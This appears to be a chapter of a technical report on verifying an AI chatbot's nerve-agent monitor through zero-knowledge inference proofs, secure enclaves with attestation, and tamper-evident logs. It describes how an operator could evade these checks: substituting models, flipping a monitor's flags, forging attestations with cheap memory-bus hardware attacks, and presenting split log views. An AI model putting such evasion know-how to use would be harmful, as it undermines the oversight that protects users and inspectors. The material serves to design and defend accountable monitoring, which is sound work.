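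zkCNN, from 2021, proved the results of convolutional networks, which people use mostly to recognise images. In 2024 zkLLM extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a later test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof was only 183 kilobytes long, and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

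The usual motive for this work is commercial. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to let customers detect a provider that secretly substitutes a smaller, cheaper model. It took about 22 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work, and its proofs are about 7 kilobytes per layer for small models.

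Zero-knowledge proofs became feasible for much larger models in 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system that proves every token (a word or piece of a word) of a model's reply. He compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| System | Model | Proving time on one graphics processor | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
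| Sable | Qwen3, 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active for each token | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | 111 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.2 billion of them active for each token | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per text | Yes |

FlashProve takes about one-fiftieth as much time as zkLLM per active parameter and token, although part of the gain comes from newer hardware. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg, who built a competing system, Sable, but he acknowledges FlashProve's advantages. Its proofs are smaller and hide the weights, and Anthropic had a computer verify the protocol's mathematics. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

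Both systems also require a change to the model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal numbers, and its results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests the machine handles at once. A proof requires one exact answer, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's in 13.7% of cases. Performance on whole tasks changed less, with a score of 81.8% on a broad knowledge test compared with the original's 83.2%. An inspectorate should therefore test the whole-number version, since that is the one the proofs cover.

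### The cost of 10 million proofs a day

FlashProve's standard proof checks only the single token that follows a text. This suits a monitor that answers yes or no, though it would be a drawback for a chatbot's long replies. If every conversation in the example fits into 1,024 tokens, each proof takes about 9.3 seconds of processor time. Proving 10 million conversations a day would therefore require about 1,075 of Nvidia's H100 processors running continuously. Each day's proofs would cost about $65,000 at $2.50 per processor-hour and take up 188 terabytes.

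Sable's figures for 4,096 tokens are higher. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, 10 million proofs a day would cost $640,000, occupy about 10,700 processors and take up 1.4 petabytes of storage. That is still far fewer processors than running BERT-base on encrypted conversations would need, because the prover works on readable text.

Each FlashProve commitment to the weights can also serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 conversations per batch, the monitor would reach that limit in about 40 hours. Making a new commitment takes 39 minutes, which is manageable, but each time the inspectorate would need evidence that the new commitment contains the same model as the old one.

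If the main concern is a secret change of target, only the flagged answers need proofs. The monitor flags about 110 conversations a day, and a single processor could prove those answers in under 20 minutes. If officials and courts accepted only reports with a valid proof, the authority could not use the monitor to obtain reports about protests. But the millions of "no" answers would go unchecked, and the company could hide a favoured customer's conversations among them.

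### Proving a random sample

The inspectorate could check the "no" answers by demanding proofs for a random sample. If a share q of the answers breaks the rule and the inspectorate picks k of them, it catches at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Share of wrong answers | Wrong answers per day | Chance of detection with 1,000 proofs | With 10,000 proofs | With 100,000 proofs |
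|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Proving a daily sample of 10,000 conversations with FlashProve costs about $65 a day, a thousandth of the cost of proving everything. The sample would expose any widespread violation within a day. If the company hid only ten conversations a day for one customer, the chance of catching it would be 1% on any given day and about 97% over a year.

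The company must commit to all its answers before anyone draws the sample, and it must not be able to influence the draw. Otherwise it could answer honestly only where it expected a check. A company that gave a wrong answer will have no valid proof, so the inspectorate must also treat a missing proof as a violation. That is fair only if an honest company can nearly always produce a valid proof.

Song (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *FlashProve-Next* that designs like FlashProve can leave an honest company unable to prove its answer. If the company serves the ordinary model and proves the whole-number version, the two will sometimes disagree. Song's system therefore keeps the ordinary model and allows for its normal rounding errors. To save work, it proves only randomly chosen pieces of the computation behind each reply.

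His figures also show that the system needs more samples when the prover derives the sample from a hash. By default, the system aims to catch replies in which at least half of the computation or of the tokens is wrong, so each sampled piece misses the problem with probability at most one half. A prover that can retry in secret might make 2⁶⁴ attempts. To keep its total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the system needs 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in all. If an outsider supplies the randomness, Song accepts a weaker guarantee, with at most 2³⁰ attempts and a chance of success below 2⁻²⁰, and 153 samples are enough.

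Proving only a sample of the computation behind a reply works against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, because most of the computation is then wrong. But a dishonest monitor could do all the work correctly and change only the final "yes" to "no", which a sample could miss. Song's system is not designed to protect against such small changes. Complete proofs of randomly chosen conversations therefore suit a monitor better. His system is also still slow. In a test with a sample of 153 pieces, it took 450 seconds to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

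*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up even more certainty for speed. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals those along a randomly chosen path through the network. The checker examines about 3.4 megabytes of data in 12 milliseconds. The revealed data include some of the model's weights. One path can also miss a deviation elsewhere, so the method depends on repeated checks and on penalties large enough to deter cheating.

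### When correctness depends on a person's judgement

The proofs described so far all concern calculations. But the mandate's test is whether a conversation gives "practical help", and the authority might have a chemist decide doubtful cases. The company would then have to prove to the inspectorate that the chemist's judgement supports a report, without showing the conversation.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no general method can do this. They use "oracle" to mean an outside source of answers, such as an expert, a laboratory test or the web. In one of their examples, an AI system concludes from an employee's medical records that she is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify this conclusion, which depends on a physician's judgement, but should not see the records. In another, a company claims that its secret molecule has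 passed certain laboratory tests.

Their argument uses a table of random zeros and ones, with, say, 20 columns and 2²⁰ (about a million) rows. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and a 0 means that the molecule passes. Anyone may look up an entry, but only by naming its row. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. Such a table has one all-zero row on average, and about 37% of tables have none. Without the secret, finding the row takes about a million attempts, and adding columns soon makes the search hopeless.

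Suppose a protocol could convince the checker without the checker looking at the secret row. A cheat whose table has no all-zero row could then pick any row, pretend that its entries are all 0, and follow the honest prover's steps. The checker would receive the same messages and see the same entries in other rows as it would with an honest prover, so it would accept a false claim. A sound protocol therefore has to make the checker look at the secret row. But the checker can do so only if it knows which row to look up, and telling it would reveal the secret.

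This rules out even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the checker may learn part of the secret but not enough to recover all of it. Giving the checker as much computing time as the original task required, or much more, does not help.

Debate does not help either. In this proposed method of supervising AI systems, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge with less time or ability. If both know the secret, a dishonest system can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single checker, so the same argument applies.

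Some private checks of a judgement may still be possible despite this result. In a random table, no entry reveals anything about the others, but real judgements often have patterns that a special protocol might exploit. The authority could also replace the chemist with a second committed model. Existing proofs would then work, because the judgement would be an ordinary calculation, but people would have to trust that model's judgement instead of the chemist's.

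Chiesa and colleagues also showed that such proofs are possible in general if the oracle signs its answers. The chemist would sign each question together with its answer. The company would keep the signed record secret and prove in zero knowledge that the recorded answers support the report and that every signature is valid. Checking a signature is an ordinary calculation, so the inspectorate never has to ask the chemist anything. The method works for every computation that consults an oracle and needs only a standard assumption about hash functions.

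The inspectorate must now trust the chemist to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key safe. If the company bribed the chemist or stole the key, it could prove false claims, and the zero-knowledge property would hide the false answers from the inspectorate. The chemist also sees every question, and therefore the confidential text.

Using people as oracles creates another difficulty, because in the mathematics an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A chemist may judge a borderline conversation differently on another day. The company could then submit the conversation repeatedly and keep only the signature that suited it, unless someone else recorded every submission.

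### Certificates for actions and audits

Proofs of compliance can also be about things other than models. For example, one could show that a sealed court order authorised a search. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach to each important action a proof that it satisfies an agreed policy. The receiving system would check the proof first and refuse the action if the proof failed. This would prevent violations, whereas a log can only help people discover them later.

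Gabbay translates each condition into an expression that equals 0 when the condition holds and is positive otherwise. He turns "and" into addition and "or" into multiplication. Suppose a report must go to official 1 or official 2 and expire after 90 days. If x is the recipient's number and d is the number of days, the policy becomes

(x − 1)² · (x − 2)² + (d − 90)² = 0.

A report to official 2 with a 90-day limit gives 0. A report to official 3 gives 4, so nobody can produce a valid certificate for it. A certificate also identifies the policy version and can keep supporting data secret.

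The nerve-agent monitor could use such certificates for its recipients, its form and its daily cap, but somebody would have to turn the rest of the mandate into a formula before certificates could cover it. Gabbay accepts that a certificate cannot show that the policy was wise or that the software translating it had no errors. His paper is a proposal with worked mathematical examples, and it includes no working system or measurements of the computing resources needed.

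Scaramuzza and colleagues built and tested ZKMLOps, but only on small models and a single workstation. In their main scenario, a bank proves to an auditor that its approved model produced a credit score. For a model with 7,800 parameters, trained on public credit data, proving took 0.7 seconds and checking took 0.15 seconds. Image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took about 8 seconds. The team has not yet tried the framework in a real audit and plans industry case studies.

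They also measured how much time sampling saves. For a tiny model with 110 parameters, proving one answer in a thousand cut the average time from about 594 milliseconds to 1.5. That is a factor of about 400, not the four orders of magnitude the paper reports. Each run had only 300 inputs, so at that rate most runs would probably contain no proof. The measurement is therefore weak evidence of what sampling would save in a service with millions of users.

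Their framework leaves what they call a "deployment integrity gap", because a company could prove that every audited answer came from the approved model and run a different one for its customers. They compare this to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently during tests than on the road. For the nerve-agent monitor, such a switch would be harder if the company made a cryptographic commitment to each day's real conversations and answers, because the inspectorate could then demand a proof for any answer the company had used. The commitment would still not reveal a second program reading the same conversations for another purpose. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend combining proofs with evidence from the hardware about which program is running.

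## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A proof that the approved model gave an answer does not show what else is running on the same machine. Hardware can supply part of that evidence. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that shields its contents even from the machine's owner. Inside one, the nerve-agent monitor could read unencrypted text at nearly full speed, and the processor would sign a report identifying the program that read it.

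### How an enclave hides a program

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides one machine among many customers, and whoever controls it can read everything in memory. A processor with enclaves prevents this by encrypting the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip and blocking all other programs, including the hypervisor, from accessing that memory. The hypervisor still starts and stops the enclave and relays its network traffic, but it handles only encrypted data.

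Intel's older secure enclave technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so existing software needs few changes. Nvidia's recent graphics processors have a similar mode, which matters because large AI models run on them.

The enclave does not make the program itself trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, points out that the technology protects the environment and not the program running in it. If the monitor's software copied every conversation to the authority, the enclave would run it just as securely. Outsiders therefore need a way to know which program is inside, and remote attestation provides it.

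### Attestation step by step

Suppose the inspectorate has approved version 7 of the monitor, and users' phones should send conversations only to machines running that version.

1. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program inside creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in the enclave.
3. The phone sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
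4. The processor signs the measurement, the enclave's public key, the random number and its own firmware version, using a key that belongs to this chip alone.
5. The phone checks the signature, and checks a certificate in which the chip maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
6. If the measurement is that of version 7 and the firmware has no known flaws, the phone encrypts the conversation with the enclave's public key.

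The measurement covers only what was in the enclave at the start. If the monitor's instruction arrives later as an ordinary message, someone can replace it without changing the measurement.

Tying the attestation to the right machine has also proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes how a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of linking an attestation to an internet connection. With all seven, a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages was among those affected.

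### The chain of trust

An attestation is only as good as the parties and processes behind it.

| Link | What outsiders rely on | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The isolation works, and only genuine chips get certificates | Hardly at all |
| Firmware | The low-level software that starts the machine has no back door | The attestation gives the version, but the code may be secret |
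| Build process | The published source code really produces the measured program | Yes, if anyone can compile the code and get an identical file |
| Source code | The program does only what the mandate allows | Yes for ordinary code, but not for a trained model's judgement |
| Physical host | Nobody tampers with the running machine | Not from the attestation |

The firmware is a weak point in practice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company that builds on enclaves, compares the three largest cloud providers. Google publishes the compiled firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code. Microsoft publishes the source code of its equivalent layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy matches it. Amazon's Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory, and Amazon openly asks customers to trust it. The author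 concludes that customers of all three still trust the operator.

### What it costs to run a language model this way

Enclaves are the practical choice for large models because the processor works on unencrypted data inside the chip. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in its 2024 review, *PCC*, that when Apple designed its cloud AI system, homomorphic encryption did not scale to large language models. An enclave usually slows a machine by a few per cent, or a few tens of per cent in bad cases, whereas computing on encrypted data made even BERT-base about 100,000 times slower.

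*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters inside Intel enclaves and lost less than 10% of throughput, the amount of text processed per second. On Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, the loss was 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured larger losses on the H100, 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another.

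Configuration may explain some of the difference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful settings, but 30–40% with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid both work for the company Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be welcome. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on another Nvidia chip, the H200, shrinks when the machine handles more and longer texts at once. That suits a monitor, which can process conversations in large batches.

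If the nerve-agent monitor needed 100 graphics processors without protection, it would need about 103 with a 3% loss of throughput and 127 with a 21% loss. With overhead in that range, the company could run the chatbot in an enclave too. Its staff would then have no readable copy of the conversations, whereas if only the monitor's copy were encrypted, they could still read the chatbot's.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

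Apple already runs a service of this kind for requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can read it. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so even an engineer repairing a fault cannot look at users' data. The servers also create new disk encryption keys at each restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

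The design also makes it hard to target a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Someone who broke into one server could therefore read a small share of all requests, but could not steer a particular journalist's requests to that server.

Apple promises to publish every version of the software it puts into service, and researchers can compare each one with the log and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces rewards for finding serious flaws and lists the parts whose source code is public, including the program on the phone that enforces the check and the filter for logs leaving a server. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled software. Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a version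 after it enters the log, so a new version may handle requests before any outsider has examined it.

The hardware requires more trust. In the original system, Apple designs the chips, runs the data centres, issues the servers' certificates and writes the phone software that checks them. If Apple gave a certificate to a machine that only imitated a protected server, phones would accept it. To make this harder, Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and several of its teams check the server again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. Users have to trust that observer because they cannot repeat the check.

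### Google's usage statistics

Google's system for usage statistics limits the operator differently. Cheu and colleagues describe its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript. A key service, itself in an enclave, releases the decryption key only to enclaves running those programs. A small language model assigns each transcript to a topic, and another program counts the topics and adds the noise that differential privacy requires. Google receives only the noisy totals. Phones upload nothing unless a public log contains both the policy and the key service's software, and anyone can rebuild the programs from open source code and compare them with the log.

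The key service also counts how often each upload has contributed to a result. Without this count, the operator could restart an enclave from an old copy and repeat a query it had already used up. In Google's design, wiping the count also destroys the decryption keys. The nerve-agent monitor would need the same protection for its cap of 200 reports a day.

The access policy does not specify the prompt that Google gives the language model. A slide from Tandon describes the system as taking "Any prompt in" and producing a noisy table of totals. That is reasonable for statistics, since the noise protects individuals whatever the prompt is, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google asked about business meetings or political opinions. A monitoring system that has to name people cannot rely on noise, so its policy would have to fix both the model and the prompt.

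Tandon's figure of ε = 1 per user for the policy's noise setting holds only if each phone uploads once in the period covered, because Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate unit.

Cheu and colleagues also say that outsiders cannot verify when the system deletes data, because an enclave has no fully trustworthy clock. Google has a good reason to set the clock correctly, since phones reject keys with the wrong dates. Enforcing the nerve-agent monitor's limits of 90 days and twelve months would depend on a similar incentive.

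Information can also leak through the size of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory use. Google is still working on this problem. AMD, responding to the paper *TDXRay*, classes the known techniques of this kind as outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. If the nerve-agent monitor sent a report right after reading a conversation, the cloud company could guess whose conversation it was without decrypting anything. The enclave could prevent this by sending 200 messages of equal length at the same time every day, most of them dummies.

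All of this assumes that the chip maker and Google do not collude. It also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware.

### Forged attestations

Researchers showed in 2025 that this second assumption is fragile. An earlier project had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports an even cheaper one by a team from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) added another in September 2026, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200. All four attacks in the table require physical access to the server.

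| Attack | Hardware cost | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Read data protected by SGX and broke AMD's attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Forged attestations that Intel's verification software accepted |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Forged Intel attestations at the highest trust level, and passed Nvidia's check while running unprotected |
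| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Took full control of virtual machines under TDX and forged attestations; more limited on AMD |

Intel and AMD both regard physical attacks as outside the scope of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise says that a fix requires hardware changes. Processors now in service will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

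In 2026, researchers disclosed other flaws that an attacker can exploit by controlling the server's software, without physical access. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports one that lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. According to Tom's Hardware, another, called Fabricked, could let a host read the protected memory and forge attestations.

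Updates can fix many flaws of this kind. An attestation includes the firmware version, so an inspectorate can reject machines that lack the update. But updates take time to arrive. For two further flaws, Skyfall and Mior, The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD dated its own fixes 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the firmware for complete machines only in November and December.

### When the operator holds the machine

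The physical attacks matter little to most customers, who worry about hackers or a dishonest employee at a keyboard. The cloud company also wants to keep both away from its servers. Large data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, so an outsider with a $50 device would struggle to reach the servers.

In a monitoring system, the operator is one of the parties that the enclave is supposed to restrain. As *AMD SEV-SNP* describes, the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too, and the design treats it as untrusted in the first role but trusted in the second. The cloud company's managers could order an attack on a server in their own building, and the building's locks would not stop them.

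The company might not have to touch the machines that run the monitor. Chuang and colleagues found that a signing key taken from one processor can produce attestations for software running on any other. The company could extract the key from a spare server, run an altered monitor on another machine and use the key to sign the attestations it presents. To prevent this, the inspectorate would have to keep a list of approved processors and accept attestations only from those, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest.

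An attack ordered from above still needs people to obtain the equipment, install it and collect the data, and any of them could tell a journalist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* therefore considers secret legal orders a threat that is less likely to be exposed. Its author suspects that chip makers keep copies of the keys they put in processors, and that a government could demand these copies along with the cloud company's cooperation. The author admits that this is speculation, but the possibility matters when the monitor's principal is a public authority, because the government behind that authority may have power over both the chip maker and the cloud company.

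### Who else could guard the hardware

One reply is to let a third party host the machines, which helps only if the new host has less reason to cheat than the old one. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple has begun to run its most demanding AI requests on Google's servers, with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple controls the software and keeps a ledger of every server, from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. Google holds the machines, so neither company could easily cheat without the other. The nerve-agent monitor could likewise run at a university. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) offers a way to show that a protected machine is in a particular provider's data centre, but it assumes that concern for its reputation will keep the provider from attacking its own hardware.

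Tamper-responding enclosures detect when someone opens them and erase the keys inside. Apple fits its servers with tamper switches, which are a good defence against technicians and thieves. A switch protects against the operator only if the operator cannot disarm or replace it, so the inspectorate would have to seal the server and keep whatever is needed to reset the switch.

Using several vendors can make forgery harder. On Google's servers, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. This protects well against a flaw in one company's product. However, TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors and defeated Nvidia's check, so the failures of different vendors are not independent.

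Running the monitor at several hosts makes false answers easier to detect but leaks more likely. Suppose three hosts each process all the conversations, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A false answer goes unnoticed only if all three are corrupt, a probability of about 0.01%. But any one corrupt host can leak the conversations, so the chance of a possible leak rises from 5% with one host to about 14% with three. Multi-party computation could split each conversation among the hosts so that none has all of it, but its overhead is too high for large models for now.

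Inspection can find a device left attached to a server, but it will probably miss one that an attacker attached briefly and removed, and the key it stole may still work. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the host signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so attestations forged under the old one fail. The inspectorate could supervise that reset, seal the server and keep it under constant watch. But Intel had not released the necessary software when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

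A separate project, also named Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm which provider controls which processor. The same author objects that checking processors one by one does not scale. That is true for an entire cloud, but a monitor that needs 127 graphics processors would fit in 16 eight-processor servers, which an inspectorate could guard.

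## Tamper-evident logs

Guards and sealed servers help ensure that the approved program is the one running. The inspectorate also needs a record of what that program did, such as which instruction it used, which conversations it flagged and who received the reports. The cloud company would normally keep this record on its own disks, where it could delete an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log lets others detect when the company has changed an old entry, though it cannot prevent the change.

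### From a chain to a tree

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the company computes a value for each entry from that entry and the previous value:

c₁ = H(entry 1), c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ entry 2), c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ entry 3), and so on.

If the company changes entry 2, c₂ and every later value change too. An inspectorate that wrote down c₁₀₀ in March can tell in June whether anyone has changed the first 100 entries. If nobody outside the company had recorded a value, the company could change entry 2, recompute the rest of the chain and present a forged log that looks valid.

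Checking a chain is also slow. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a reader has to recompute nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, makes this much faster.

Suppose the log has eight entries. The company hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring values in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78, and hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678. Finally, it hashes these two together to get the root, which it signs and publishes.

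An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the company supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes entry 3 to get h3, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the nerve-agent monitor logged all its conversations for a year, the log would have 3.65 billion entries and a proof would need 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

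A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Suppose the inspectorate kept the root of the six-entry log, which was the hash of h1234 and h56. The company now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The inspectorate hashes the first two together and should get the old root. It then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If both match, nobody has changed the first six entries.

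### Different logs for different readers

These proofs show only that an entry belongs under a particular root. The company could present a split view, in which it keeps one log for the inspectorate and another for the authority, and leaves a search for protesters out of the inspectorate's version. Each log would pass every check because its reader never sees the other one.

*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence in which readers compare the roots they have received. The company signs every root, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that it cheated. But the readers have to be in contact with each other, and the company may know which of them are not.

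Independent witnesses can prevent a split view, in which a log operator shows different readers conflicting roots. Each witness remembers the last root it accepted and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof. Suppose readers accept a root only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If only three signatures were required, one dishonest witness could be enough to allow a split view. Witnesses see only hashes, so a university or a foreign regulator could serve as one without access to anyone's conversations.

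### Certificate Transparency

Tamper-evident logs have their longest record of success in web security. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it uses a certificate to identify the site's public key. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone then used the certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran.

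Google's engineers developed Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities submit their certificates to public Merkle-tree logs and site owners can watch them for certificates they never ordered. In September 2015 Google found one for google.com that a subsidiary of Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued without Google's permission. Symantec said it was a test and reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google's browser, Chrome, later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

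Chrome and other major browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from logs, usually at least two. A certificate authority could still issue a certificate without logging it, but most browsers would not accept it. This requirement accounts for much of the system's success, because logging does not depend on the authorities' goodwill.

Tamper-evident logs reveal misuse only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a name-lookup service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its alerts had failed.

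### AUDIT and sealed surveillance orders

Certificates are public, but surveillance records usually have to stay secret for a time. To get a suspect's e-mails, US police obtain an order from a judge and take it to the e-mail company, which hands over the data. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

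*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses complaints by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge. He found that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent, and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance takes place. The paper also mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. In the paper's design, called AUDIT, each party posts to a public log.

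| Party | What it commits to | What it publishes with the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The order | At least the date on which the seal expires |
| Police agency | Its request to the company | A zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order |
| Company | The data it handed over | A zero-knowledge proof that it handed over only what the order and the request covered |

The public can see immediately that an order exists, but not whom it concerns. Once the seal expires, people know to ask for the order, and the judge's commitment lets them check that nobody has altered it. The Brooklyn prosecutor would have had trouble producing a valid proof because no judge had committed to his orders. If naming the exact order would reveal too much, the police can prove that their request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

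The proofs the team built covered less than the design did. They show that two commitments hide the same text, such as an e-mail address. That would catch a detective who swapped in someone else's address, but it would not show that the company stayed within the order's dates or that the judge was right to issue the order.

Each proof took 287 bytes. Producing one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking a match against 1,000 orders took about a third of a second. These times are short compared with the hours or days that the paperwork for an order often takes. However, the proof system depends on secret random numbers chosen at the start, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court, generate the numbers together, which is safe if at least one destroys its part.

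Judges can also compute joint statistics without revealing their own figures, using secret shares as the three cloud companies do. The United States has about 900 federal judges, and they cannot all stay online for a long calculation, so each judge splits their figure into twelve shares, sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts and logs off. The figure stays secret unless someone compromises all twelve courts.

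The appeals courts took less than 20 seconds to do their part in adding up figures from 1,000 judges. When all the judges took part directly, adding up figures from 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. Counting how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google's data would be much slower, since large tests of that kind took tens of minutes. The team ran these tests on one computer with random figures, so the results do not show how the calculation would perform on a real network. But courts and companies publish such statistics only once or twice a year, so even a much slower calculation would be fast enough.

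Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, two members of the AUDIT team, had published an earlier design in 2017 for the court that oversees US intelligence surveillance, which meets in secret. Under that design, agencies would prove that their recorded actions were consistent with rulings the public could not read. The design had no role for companies, and AUDIT added a working implementation and the joint statistics.

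VAMS, the system Hicks and colleagues propose, also lets individuals find requests for their own phone or medical records. Auditors judge whether each request was justified and publish statistics that the public can verify. VAMS does not use zero-knowledge proofs, which Hicks and colleagues consider unnecessary where the law itself is public. They also argue that software cannot reliably decide whether a request was "necessary and proportionate", so people have to review it afterwards. The same seems true of the nerve-agent monitor, whose mandate depends on the phrase "practical help".

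No court appears to have adopted AUDIT or either of the other designs, so none has been tested in practice with careless clerks or with officials who want it to fail.

### Events that nobody logs

A Merkle tree protects an entry only after it has been logged. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone cannot make a log match what happened, but they argue that the police and the companies still have reasons to log honestly. A company can report an agency's unlogged request to the judge, and the agency can report a company that fails to log its answer.

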